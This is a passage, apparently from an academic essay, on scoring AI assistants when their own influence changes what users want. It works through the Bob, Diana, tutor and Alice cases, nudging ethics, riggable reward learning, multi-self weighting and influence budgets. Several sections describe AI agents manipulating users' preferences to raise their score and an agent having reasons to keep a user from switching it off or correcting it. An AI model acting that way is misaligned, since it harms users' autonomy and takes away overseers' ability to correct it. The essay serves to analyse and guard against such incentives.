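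The reply depends on her minding about it now. Someone who loves grapes may give a high rating to eating grapes in old age, but this probably means only that they would enjoy some grapes today. Moreno calls such attitudes merely counterfactual and gives them no weight in judging how well off someone is. So this defence of past desires can support giving weight to Derek's ambition, which he actually had, but not to a preference he would have formed only if the assistant had left him alone.

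### Margo's instructions

The same conflict arises in medicine when someone with dementia seems content with a life they earlier said they didn't want. Ronald Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993) discusses Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he knew. Dworkin supposes that, before her illness, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease once she had dementia. He asks whether doctors should obey it.

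Dworkin thinks Margo's earlier decision has authority. He distinguishes people's *experiential interests*, in pleasure and comfort, from their *critical interests*, in living by their convictions about what makes a life good. Margo can no longer form such convictions, but he holds that her life as a whole can still go better or worse by the ones she had. He understands autonomy as the right to shape one's life according to one's own values. Margo used that right when she signed, and she did not withdraw the decision while she was still capable of autonomy.

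Rebecca Dresser answered him in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She argues that people who sign advance directives often know little about what living with dementia is like, and doctors need not check their understanding as they would before an operation. The signers also can't reconsider when the time comes. Many people, she adds, don't care about giving their lives the overall shape Dworkin describes. Margo enjoys her days, and withholding ordinary treatment would harm her for the sake of values she can no longer understand.

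Dworkin's argument depends on Margo having thought about her future and left instructions, so defenders of uninfluenced preferences can't rely on it. The person a user would have been without an AI agent never existed and left no instructions, and a designer's estimate of what that person would want is not an exercise of anyone's autonomy. At most, Dworkin's argument supports serving past preferences, and only for people who can no longer decide for themselves. Margo could have torn up her document while she was well, and on Dworkin's view a competent user can likewise cancel an earlier instruction to an assistant.

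In another respect, the comparison favours uninfluenced preferences, because Margo's carers didn't cause her dementia. If a nursing home had drugged her into contentment because contented patients are cheaper to look after, it could hardly defend itself by pointing out that she was content.

### When the user asks the agent to stop

Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later she tells it to forget that instruction and order her a burger. Whether the assistant should obey depends on whose preferences it serves and on why she is asking:

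| Why Alice asks | Serving current preferences | Serving past preferences | Serving uninfluenced preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has a craving that she would have had anyway | Orders it | Refuses | Orders it |
| Her doctor has told her that the problem is gone | Orders it | Refuses, if it follows her words to the letter | Orders it |
| The assistant has played down her health worries to keep her satisfied | Orders it | Refuses | Refuses |
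| The assistant has explained her test results accurately, and they are reassuring | Orders it | Refuses | Refuses |

The answers in the uninfluenced column depend only on whether the assistant caused the change in what Alice wants. Refusing makes sense if the assistant has soothed her with half-truths, but if it has told her the truth, refusing means ignoring a sincere and well-founded change of mind. In the same column, the assistant gives in to a passing craving that it didn't cause, which is the case Alice's original instruction was most clearly meant to cover.

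The assistant also has to guess whether Alice would have dropped her rule by now without its influence. It treats her requests as evidence of what she would have wanted in that case. Suppose it starts with a 20% chance that she would have dropped the rule. It expects her to ask for a burger with 90% probability if she would have, and 60% if she would not, because of the effect it has had on her. When she asks, the chance that she would have changed her mind anyway rises only to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%, so an assistant that acts on the more likely possibility keeps refusing. Asking again barely helps, because she would also ask again if the assistant had persuaded her.

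Better engineering would not easily remove this problem. Armstrong and colleagues call a process for learning goals *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can change the goal it should expect to end up with. They conclude that a process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Alice, for example, corrects the assistant in response to what it does and tells her, so if her corrections change its goal, it can influence that goal by influencing her. To prevent this, designers must settle a great deal before they switch the agent on. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that people want to stay involved so that they can correct a badly specified goal when the agent finds an unintended way to score well. They leave open whether some compromise could be almost impossible to rig and still easy to modify.

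Designers could include Alice's *meta-preferences*, her preferences about how her preferences may change, in the score. Most people presumably want an assistant to obey their latest instruction, and would have wanted this without its influence. If the score included that wish, the assistant would honour most requests to stop. This wouldn't settle Alice's case, because she asked in advance for the opposite.

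Designers could also give her an off switch that works regardless of the assistant's score. She could then turn the assistant off but still couldn't correct it. If the assistant expects to score more by running longer, it has a reason to keep her from using the switch. An agent that serves her current preferences remains correctable, but it has a similar reason to influence her corrections.

### Manipulated people have current preferences too

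The main objection to serving the person as they are now is that the real-time objective rewards the system for converting Bob. After his conversion, Bob lives with the results of what the system shows him, agrees to see more of it, and would complain if it stopped, so every reason for listening to the actual person is a reason for listening to him.

Some defenders think the wrong lies in how the system changed Bob, so designers should prohibit manipulation and then let the agent serve whatever people want. They need a test for which influence to prohibit. Carroll and colleagues discuss two from the literature on nudging, which means steering people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein propose that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off afterwards by their own judgement. Bob's conversion passes this test, although it is the kind of influence these defenders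 want to prohibit. Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge can cause the person to approve of it, and proposes that the person should approve both before and after. That test protects Bob, who would have objected beforehand, and Derek, who objects afterwards. But it gives the earlier Bob a veto, so the agent no longer serves only the person as they are now.

Banning particular methods, such as lying and flattery, avoids giving anyone a veto, but the agent still has an incentive to change people by any method the rules allow. The feed that turns its readers into panda enthusiasts, for example, does so without lying. Carroll and colleagues examine the strictest possible rule, under which the agent serves current preferences but must let people's preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. Under this rule the agent leaves Bob and Derek alone, but in most of the examples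 Carroll and colleagues give, the only policy the rule favours is doing nothing.

The other reply is to serve people's considered preferences instead of their momentary ones. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user in whom a deliberate "system 2" decides whether to engage with an item and an impulsive "system 1" decides for how long. For example, someone wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Once the singer comes on, they keep listening, so a platform that maximises listening time learns to play more of that singer.

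Such a user can correct the platform, but only by turning down music they would partly enjoy. If the singer holds their attention for ten minutes on average and calm music for four, calm music becomes the better choice for the platform only if they accept the singer less than 40% of the time. Shirali proves that this strategy benefits only users who plan far enough ahead. The others in effect become aligned with the algorithm's objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that means "not this", greatly reduces how far ahead users need to plan.

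That is a practical way to give considered preferences more influence, at least in theory, but the model holds the user's interests fixed throughout a session. It describes a person who gives in to temptation. Bob has changed his mind, so even after careful thought he may conclude that he wants more conspiracy content.

Designers could go further and ask what Bob would want if he were fully informed. This might work where his outlook rests on false beliefs. Bykvist doubts that it works in general, because what people would want with all the facts still depends on their character and ideals, which may be what has changed. If designers instead define fully informed preferences as whatever is objectively worth wanting, Bob's informed preferences will be right by definition, but the designers will have decided what is good for him.

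## The case for influence that helps: teaching, therapy and changed minds

People often pay someone to change what they want. Clients who dread exercise hire a trainer partly in the hope of dreading it less. Patients go to therapy to stop wanting to drink or avoid other people, and parents are grateful to a teacher who gets their son to like books. These changes are a large part of the service, and an AI agent that gets no credit for them has no reason to bring them about.

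Carroll and colleagues make this point about educational assistants and therapy chatbots, and they list the loss of such influence as a weakness of the natural shifts objective. One of their examples is a chatbot whose user approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. If designers train it on what he approves of at the start, it will probably encourage those habits, even if he would later have questioned them. Scoring it on the preferences he would have had without its influence helps only if he would have questioned the habits on his own. An agent scored this way has the least incentive to change people who wouldn't have changed by themselves, and they are often the people who most need a therapist.

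The loss is smaller for someone who already wants to change, such as a smoker who would like to quit. Under the natural shifts objective, a year without cigarettes scores well even if the agent achieved this by reducing his craving, because he would have wanted to quit anyway. Under a path-specific objective, the agent gets no credit for this if designers treat the craving as delicate, because the score is then based on a prediction that he will go on smoking however well the treatment works.

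### The tutor who never sets a puzzle

A small example with invented numbers shows what happens to someone who doesn't yet want to change. An AI tutor has ten lessons with a pupil who finds mathematics dull and would have gone on finding it dull without the tutor. Two lessons of puzzles are enough to get her interested, and she then stays interested. She rates each kind of lesson as follows:

| Lesson | While uninterested | Once interested |
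|---|---|---|
| Exam practice | 3 | 2 |
| Puzzles | −1 | 5 |
| Number theory | −4 | 8 |

The totals for two possible courses are:

| Course | Uninfluenced preferences | Preferences she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Ten lessons of exam practice | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| Two of puzzles, then eight of number theory | −2 − 32 = −34 | 10 + 64 = 74 |

Without the tutor's influence, the pupil would prefer to spend every lesson on exam practice, so the tutor never sets a puzzle or teaches number theory. It may teach exam technique very well, and the pupil passes, but she never finds out that she would have liked the subject. If a classmate had got her interested, the tutor would switch to number theory, because her preferences would have changed without its influence.

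But scoring by later preferences doesn't identify good teaching either. Suppose the tutor also has a matching game with hardly any mathematics in it. After two sessions the pupil is hooked and rates every session at 9. By the preferences she ends up with, ten sessions of the game score 90, which beats number theory, the earlier winner only because the game wasn't on offer.

### Skill, belief and taste

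Much of what a tutor does leaves the pupil's tastes alone. A pupil who learns to add fractions has gained a skill, and one who learns that a third is less than a half has replaced a false belief with a true one. Whether an agent with a path-specific objective gets credit for this depends on what its designers have put into the delicate state:

| What the lesson changes | Only tastes are delicate | Tastes and beliefs are delicate | Everything in the pupil's mind is delicate |
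|---|---|---|---|
| A skill | Counts | Counts, unless it depends on a new belief | Doesn't count |
| A belief | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| A taste | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Even when a change in the pupil counts, the agent gains from it only if she would have valued the result even without being changed, as she would value passing her exam. Under the widest definition, a path-specific tutor has no reason to teach anything, because it calculates her exam result as if she knew only what she would have known without the lessons.

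The published definitions tend to be broad. Farquhar and colleagues say it may be unethical for a system to systematically influence people's beliefs, as well as their preferences and political views. The cognitive state in the natural shifts objective also includes beliefs. That objective does predict the pupil's real exam result, so a new skill can raise the score. But it can penalise telling people the truth. Suppose a woman believes that a chalk pill protects her heart, and she rates each day at 5 if she takes it and 0 if she doesn't. If an agent tells her what is in the pill and she stops buying it, the agent loses five points a day, because the objective still uses the ratings she would have given if she had gone on believing in the pill.

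Carroll and colleagues find it strange to treat a change of mind about the facts as a change of preferences. They have the same doubt about appetite, and give the example of someone who no longer wants breakfast because they have just eaten it. If designers counted hunger as part of the cognitive state, they would score an assistant that had cooked breakfast by the preferences of someone still hungry, and a second breakfast would score as high as the first.

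So designers have good reason to keep the delicate state narrow. But an agent may then change people's beliefs to raise its score, and a convenient falsehood may raise it more than the truth. If the woman enjoys her faith in the pill, encouraging it raises the agent's score. Carroll and colleagues suggest rating events as the person would rate them with correct beliefs, which would remove that gain. Someone then has to decide which beliefs are correct. That is easy for chalk and fractions but much harder for politics. Beliefs are also hard to separate from tastes, since current methods for learning what people want pick up beliefs, moods and appetites together.

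### What AI tutors have achieved

Recent randomised trials give some idea of how much good teaching is at stake. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes one in which 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools worked through mathematics questions online. Pupils who got the first question of a topic wrong received a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with an AI model whose messages a person checked before sending. They then answered the first question of the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after help from the supervised AI, 60.7% after help from a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. The AI's lead over human tutors may be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points, but the evidence for its lead over hints is much stronger.

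*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) describes a larger trial, with 1,763 pupils at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Over eight weeks, teachers were to use Google's AI model Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons. The paper reports an average gain of 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a typical pupil from the middle of the comparison group to about its 60th percentile.

Results from ordinary American schools are weaker. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Pupils in randomly chosen grades spent their remedial mathematics sessions on the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints but not answers. These pupils gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what earlier research would predict from the same practice without the AI. The median pupil sent the tutor a message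 on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Of all messages, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the main obstacle was engagement, not access. Most of these pupils could have had help but didn't want it, much like the invented pupil who never gets a puzzle. An agent scored on their uninfluenced preferences has no reason to make them want help more. Such an agent might still teach well, because designers can sometimes get pupils to use a tutor without changing their preferences, for example by having it open automatically.

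An agent that served pupils' current preferences would also have problems. In the British trial, pace was the most common reason the human supervisors changed the AI's messages, accounting for 44.3% of their edits. Pupils who already had the right answer often wanted to leave while the AI was still asking them to explain it. The supervisors had to judge whether another question would teach pupils something or only annoy them.

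These trials mainly measure skill, but skill and taste can change together. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI and some without. Those with AI did better on a test taken without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. Students with AI also reported enjoying the learning more. Scoring the skill but not the enjoyment requires separating two effects of the same session. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026) registers a larger British trial that may provide more evidence on enjoyment, since its outcomes include pupils' motivation.

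### Diana on the sofa

Carroll and colleagues use the case for good influence to argue against every general scoring rule. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her sofa. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired or makes her tired again. She wants to be left alone while she is tired, but once she is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she will be too tired to want it.

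Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same four ratings as Bob, with a nudge in place of the conspiracy content, so a nudge gets −100 from her when she is tired and 100 when she is energised. The actions also have the same effects, so the two cases differ only in their labels. A scoring rule that uses only the ratings and the effects of actions must therefore recommend the same thing in both. Over a long enough period, an agent optimising the real-time objective nudges Diana and converts Bob, while one optimising the natural shifts objective leaves them both alone. If the right course is to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, no such rule can be right about both.

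That conclusion depends on the "if", which Carroll and colleagues assume only for the sake of argument. They consider leaving Diana alone roughly acceptable and nudging her hard to judge, since she may be entitled to her evening on the sofa. A defender of uninfluenced preferences can therefore accept that the cases are alike and say that the agent should leave both people alone. But one case of welcome influence with the same structure is enough for the argument. A stroke patient may hate being urged to do her exercises until they begin to work, then be glad of the urging, but slip back whenever it stops. Many people who would leave Diana alone would want a physiotherapist to keep encouraging this patient.

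One could also object that the numbers wouldn't match. A tired person might rate a nudge at −2, while Bob might rate becoming a conspiracy theorist far lower. Carroll and colleagues reply that designers could easily end up with the same numbers in practice, particularly if ratings from different people, or from one person at different times, have no common scale. For example, Diana and Bob may each use −100 to mean only "the worst thing on the list".

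### Honesty and consent

The obvious reply is that the description omits important differences between the two cases. The conspiracy content is presumably false, while the trainer can be honest. Diana presumably installed the trainer herself, while nobody asked Bob whether he wanted to become a believer. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument relies partly on this incomplete description.

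Adding honesty separates Bob's case from Diana's, but designers must decide how to add it. They could subtract a fixed number of points for dishonest influence, but converting Bob gains 32,650 points over a year of daily decisions under the real-time objective, so any smaller penalty would fail to protect him. Honesty works better as a rule that the agent may not break, however many points it would gain, but someone must define honesty. A feed could give Bob a false overall impression by showing him only accurate reports of doctors' mistakes until he distrusted all medicine.

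Consent is harder to apply. Diana objects to the nudge while she is on the sofa, so her consent helps only if an earlier agreement can bind her now. The pupil never agreed to become interested in mathematics, and would probably have said no. Carroll and colleagues note that their framework can't directly represent people's meta-preferences, and suggest letting people rate the change from one outlook to another as well as the events. Bob could then object to the conversion itself, and Diana could welcome becoming energised even while she finds the nudge annoying.

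The reply therefore refutes the claim that no score could treat both cases correctly. But a score that uses only people's ratings of events still fails, because someone must also decide that honesty and consent count, and what counts as honest. That is easy for two toy cases, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could list in advance everything that matters on a social media feed, where every post influences someone.

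AI influence can also lead people to doubt conspiracy theories they already believe. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which brief conversations with an AI reduced participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average, for at least two months. Someone who started at 80 on a 100-point scale would drop to 64, so a typical participant became more doubtful but did not necessarily change their mind.

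Suppose one of these believers would have gone on believing without the AI. If beliefs are part of the delicate state, a score based on uninfluenced preferences gives the agent no credit for changing his mind, and penalizes it whenever he doesn't get the content he would have wanted. If only tastes are delicate, the agent can gain by correcting him, as long as the truth helps him get something he already wanted, such as healthy children. An agent that serves his current preferences has a reason to correct him only if that leads to higher ratings later. Most people probably approve of these conversations because the AI was right, a fact that all of these scores can leave out.

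### Coming to value something new

Philosophers have tried to say when a change in someone's values is acceptable without first deciding which values are best. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that people can work rationally towards a value they don't yet fully hold. Someone who finds classical music tedious may keep going to concerts because they suspect they are missing something. Callard calls such reasons *proleptic*, meaning they rest on a partial, anticipatory grasp of something good. An assistant that helps with such a project serves a wish the person already has. But the pupil who finds mathematics dull has no such suspicion, so Callard's account supports teaching her only after someone has made her curious.

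L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), explains why asking the pupil first may not help. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Beforehand, people can't properly judge how much they would value the life that follows. Paul suggests they can still choose it to find out what it is like and who they will become. Tomašev and colleagues cite this work as part of the case against holding people to their present values. It is equally a reason not to treat the uninterested pupil's −4 for number theory as an informed judgment. But Bob couldn't judge a believer's life from the inside either, and few people think this weakens his objection.

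In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. On her account, a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the more easily they can slow, stop or redirect it. She compares a man who suspects that jazz has something to offer and spends weeks listening to it with a woman whom a cult has brainwashed into loving jazz. Both end up loving jazz, but only the man directed the change. Ammann also considers a person who becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommender system keeps showing them videos about it, a case she finds neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

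This test gives a reason to treat Bob and Diana differently, although both can switch off their apps. Conspiracy content may teach Bob to distrust anyone who could correct him, which makes the change harder to reverse, while exercise doesn't make it harder to give up exercise. The test works less well for children, who can't walk out of school, and Ammann names education and parenting as areas where the account needs further testing. She also accepts the drawback that someone who freely reads their way into a hateful ideology has changed legitimately, because the test concerns the process and not the result.

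Ammann's second concern, preventing good changes, applies to an agent that relies on an old picture of its user. Tomašev and colleagues simulate a population in which each person's AI assistant pulls them towards its record of their past values while social conditions change. A strong, fixed pull keeps people from adapting. This shows how an assistant that tried to be faithful to its user could hold them back if its influence worked this way. But the researchers built the pull into the model, so the simulation can't show that real assistants have this effect.

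### Who decides what helps

An agent that is allowed to change people for the better needs a standard of "better", and its designers will probably supply it. In Diana's case, they might call the energised Diana her higher self, and a company that sells workouts has a reason to agree. Path-specific objectives spare designers most of this judgement, but Farquhar and colleagues admit that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

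Assistants may favour conventional values even when nobody has told them to improve anyone. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on behaviours that support people's control over their own lives. In one set of tests, a simulated user had to weigh a very unusual value, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, against an ordinary benefit such as money. A model lost points for steering the user towards the ordinary benefit. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but scored lowest on this measure. Reminding someone about money can be honest advice, so a low score doesn't prove manipulation. But an assistant can support people's independence in most respects and still push them towards what most people want.

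*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role, so that designers don't make the decision alone. Parents, teachers and pupils could agree that a mathematics tutor should try to make the subject interesting but should not get children hooked on a matching game. People who sign up for an AI personal trainer expect it to urge them to exercise, whereas nobody has given a news feed the job of changing its readers' beliefs. This approach treats Bob and Diana differently without a formula over their ratings, although the people who negotiate a standard can also be wrong about what is good for a pupil. A general-purpose assistant is a harder case because it has no single role, and whoever sets its standard must decide when it may teach someone who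 has asked only for the answer.

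## The case for giving several selves a say

An agent that serves the preferences Derek would have had makes him a miserable poet, while one that serves whatever Bob wants at each step turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Both designs let only one version of the person rate each moment. A compromise is to count the ratings of several versions. Philosophers often call these versions *selves*. They are the same person at different times or in different possible lives, with different preferences.

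### Weighted shares

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew compares someone facing a life-changing choice to the head of a group whose members disagree. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, uses the comparison to work out when a government may nudge people into choices that will change their values. Each self rates the whole of a possible life, and the person choosing gives each self a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The value of a life *h* is then

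**G(h) = Σᵢ wᵢ × uᵢ(h)**

where uᵢ(h) is the rating that self *i* gives the life and wᵢ is that self's weight. The sum covers only selves who exist in that life. So if an assistant has turned a man into a vegetarian, the meat eater he would otherwise be today has no share in judging the result, although the meat eater he really was last year does.

In Pettigrew's main example, someone rates a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would rate parenthood at 128 after adopting a child. If they give their present self three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 128) = 38. The child-free life scores 12 under any weights, because their ratings don't change if they stay child-free. On this view, a nudge towards adoption is legitimate if the weighted scores favour it both before and after.

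A person's approval both before and after a nudge is not enough to justify it. Pettigrew describes another person who rates parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120, but who after adopting would rate them at 12 and 8. This person prefers parenthood throughout, yet adopting takes them from a life they rate at 120 to one they rate at 12. With the same weights as before, parenthood scores (¾ × 128) + (¼ × 12) = 99, which is less than the 120 for remaining child-free, so the nudge fails.

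The method can also protect Bob, depending on the weights. Over three steps, his original self rates constant conspiracy content at −300, and the believer he would become rates it at 300. If the system leaves him alone, he never becomes a believer, and the total is 30.

| Weight on Bob's original self | Always show the content | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| One third, so that each step counts equally | 100 | 30 |
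| 45% | 30 | 30 |
| Three quarters | −150 | 30 |

Pettigrew would use Bob's own weights, not the system's. In his view, people normally owe each of their selves some weight, and perhaps more to a past self who made sacrifices for them. They may also favour selves they identify with, and they may ignore a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. Bob could therefore give the believer no weight if he found the believer's values abhorrent. A training penalty in the 2022 recommender paper also mixes three sets of preferences, but its designers chose the mixture.

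Many people have never thought about such weights. In that case, Pettigrew allows a nudge only if there is strong evidence that the person would choose weights that favour it. He worries about governments, and perhaps others with great power over someone's life, shaping goals that the person hasn't yet settled. A company whose assistant advises someone every day might have that kind of power. But to apply his condition, designers would again have to guess what someone would have decided in circumstances that never arose.

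If the designers instead ask Bob for his weights while the system is running, the agent can gain by persuading him to trust his future self more. Weighting the selves stops a person who never existed from overruling the one who does, but even fixed weights leave the agent an incentive to influence Bob. With three quarters of the weight on his original self, converting him still scores higher if the believer rates each piece of content above 340 instead of at 100, so the agent would do best by making him a fanatic.

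### A veto for every possible self

Giving every self a veto avoids both the weights and the need to put different selves' ratings on one scale. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose that an agent should be at least as good as no agent according to every set of preferences it could lead the person to have. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total rating of everything that happens under policy π, with the preferences θ rating every step. The policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

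**EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing), for every reachable θ**

A set of preferences is reachable if at least one policy gives the person some chance of coming to hold it. The agent must choose a passing policy that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning no other passing policy is better by one reachable set of preferences and at least as good by all the others.

For Bob, only doing nothing passes. Suppose the system runs for H steps and expects to show him the content n times. His original self rates this at −100n + 10(H − n) = 10H − 110n and rates doing nothing at 10H, so showing him the content n times rates at least as high as doing nothing only if n is zero. The believer would like n as large as possible, but he can't override the veto. Diana's ratings are the same as Bob's, so the trainer also has to do nothing, which leaves her on the sofa.

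The same holds if Bob is already a believer when someone switches the system on, since he could still return to his original outlook. He then rates the system's inaction over three steps at −300. The rule ensures that no self does worse than it would without an agent, but a self may do very badly without one.

It is less strict where the selves disagree less. Suppose that the pupil who finds mathematics dull would rate having no lesson at 0, whether or not she became interested. Two lessons of puzzles and eight of number theory still fail, because her uninterested self rates them at −34. But six lessons of exam practice and four of number theory pass:

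| Course | Uninterested self | Interested self |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 0 | 0 |
| Ten of exam practice | 30 | 20 |
| Six of exam practice, four of number theory | 18 − 16 = 2 | 12 + 32 = 44 |

The rule permits either course. But the mixed course contains no puzzles, so the pupil never becomes interested. She sits through four lessons she dislikes, and the only self who would have enjoyed them never exists.

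Every self can also approve of a change that leaves the person less satisfied. For example, an assistant can frighten Charlie into drinking more water. Carroll and colleagues calculate that the veto rule allows this, a result they find hard to judge. Each possible Charlie thinks two units of water are at least as good as one, but the real Charlie's rating of his situation falls from −1 to −5. Pettigrew's method would reject the change if Charlie gave his original self three quarters of the weight, because the weighted rating would be (¾ × 0) + (¼ × −5) = −1.25, slightly below the −1 he started with.

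The number of vetoes also grows with the agent's power to persuade. An assistant that could talk someone into almost any outlook would need the approval of almost every self that person could become. Adding an ideal, fully informed self to the list, as some philosophers might want, would make the test even harder to pass. *Constructive Alignment* criticises this caution, because doing nothing always passes and may often be the only option that does. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, and suggest that if no useful action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

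### Asking people how they want to change

Suppose a feed shows two people the same cookery videos and both come to love mushrooms. One had always wanted to like them, and the other resents the change. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that designers can't tell a welcome change from manipulation by tracing its causes. The feed caused both changes, so "causal analysis alone won't cut it". They make this objection to path-specific objectives and to the earlier recommender work by Carroll and colleagues.

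On this view, designers need to know a person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Some concern present tastes. For example, someone might enjoy a film and wish they didn't. Others concern future tastes. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also care about how their tastes change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues call these wishes *preference-change preferences* in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022). Someone might be glad to acquire a taste through cooking lessons but object to acquiring it through covert advertising.

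Such wishes can be quite precise. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018), a man called Giang values seriousness in everything he does. He doesn't want to give that up, but he would like to care slightly more about frivolity, as his friend Gail does, and he expects that spending time with her would help. An agent that knew this could encourage him to see Gail, and would know not to make him abandon his seriousness.

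Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask permission before showing it, much as a film's classification warns viewers about its content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred. Someone whose viewing history suggests a love of 1970s musicals could then say that this was a passing whim.

Asking permission in advance restores some of the good influence lost when an agent is scored on uninfluenced preferences, but the permission becomes harder to interpret once the person has changed. Suppose a man who dislikes running asks an assistant in January to coach him until he enjoys it. He tells it to wake him three mornings a week and ignore his complaints until April. One wet morning in February, he orders it to stop. He still dislikes running, so the assistant hasn't yet changed his tastes, and the conflict is between his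 plan and his wish to stay in bed.

In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) discusses similar cases, such as installing an app that cuts off one's access to social media after five minutes. The app takes an option from the later self, which seems to reduce that self's autonomy. But the person as a whole may still be directing their own life. Pettigrew leaves open which kind of autonomy should take priority, so his account doesn't settle whether the assistant should let the man sleep.

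By April the man loves running and asks the assistant to make him keener still. The assistant hadn't touched his tastes when he made his January request, but it helped to create the enthusiasm behind this one. If his latest consent is always enough, he may change far more than he intended. Suppose that, however much he runs, he would welcome wanting to run two more hours a week. Five such changes would take him from no running to ten hours a week with his agreement each time, though in January he would have refused to become someone who runs that much. But if only the January consent counts, a keen runner has to accept limits set by his earlier self, who disliked running. He could have reduced the problem by naming a maximum in January, if he had foreseen the need for one.

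Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be steadier than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But Pettigrew points out that the two kinds of preference often change together. People who become parents may come to prefer family life to time with friends, and also to prefer being the kind of person who does.

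Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could influence users' meta-preferences first and then change their tastes with apparent permission. They don't know how easy that would be. Designers could remove the incentive to do this by using the meta-preferences that the person would have had without the agent. The uninfluenced person would then decide how the agent may change the real person, but not everyday matters such as what the real person gets for dinner. The pupil who finds mathematics dull would still lose out, because she has no wish to like it.

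### A budget for influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose limiting how much an agent may change someone. Their agent pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to several constraints. One of these, *bounded influence*, compares the person's preferences with those they would have under a baseline policy. If θₜ stands for the preferences at time *t*, π for the agent's policy and π₀ for the baseline policy, the distance at time *t* is

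**Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀] )**

Here E again stands for an average, and d is whatever measure of distance the designers choose. The agent must keep within two limits:

**Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t**

B is a budget for the whole period and δ is a cap that applies at each step.

This rule still needs the counterfactual person, but only as a baseline. An assistant that follows it can buy vegetables for the new vegetarian, because it is trying to promote his well-being and doesn't judge his dinner by the counterfactual man's tastes. The rule can also stop the runner's gradual drift if designers keep comparing him with the man he would have been without a coach.

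Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline in education could be a human tutor rather than an absent or passive agent. That choice can reverse what the rule requires. Suppose a pupil's interest in mathematics would be 20 out of 100 if nobody taught her and 60 with a human tutor, and the rule allows a difference of at most 15 from the baseline. An AI tutor may raise her interest to at most 35 if the baseline is no teaching, but must raise it to at least 45 if the baseline is the human tutor.

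The formula's cap limits a person's distance from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. An agent may therefore move someone the full distance in a single step. The budget adds up distances over time, so a small lasting change can use more of it than a large brief one. Raising someone's interest by 10 points for 100 weeks uses 1,000 points, while a 40-point obsession that disappears after 10 weeks uses 400. And because the formula compares averages, it registers no influence from a feed that is equally likely to push a reader 30 points to the political left or 30 to the right. Designers could fix this last fault by comparing the full range of possible outcomes.

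A limit on the amount of influence also treats a new love of chamber music the same as a new belief in conspiracies, if both are equally far from the baseline. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other constraints. The agent must not act in ways that are expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences, which would protect Bob if the conspiracy content is false. The person at the end must also not strongly regret what happened, but that wouldn't protect Bob, because by then he believes the conspiracies and is pleased.

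If changing people raises the agent's estimate of their well-being, the agent still has a reason to use its whole budget. A very low budget would reduce that danger but would also block help that some people badly need. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's path already involves serious harm, such as addiction. If a heavy drinker would have gone on craving alcohol without the agent, every week the agent helps weaken that craving counts against its budget.

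## Which uninfluenced person: fixed at the start or renewed at each decision

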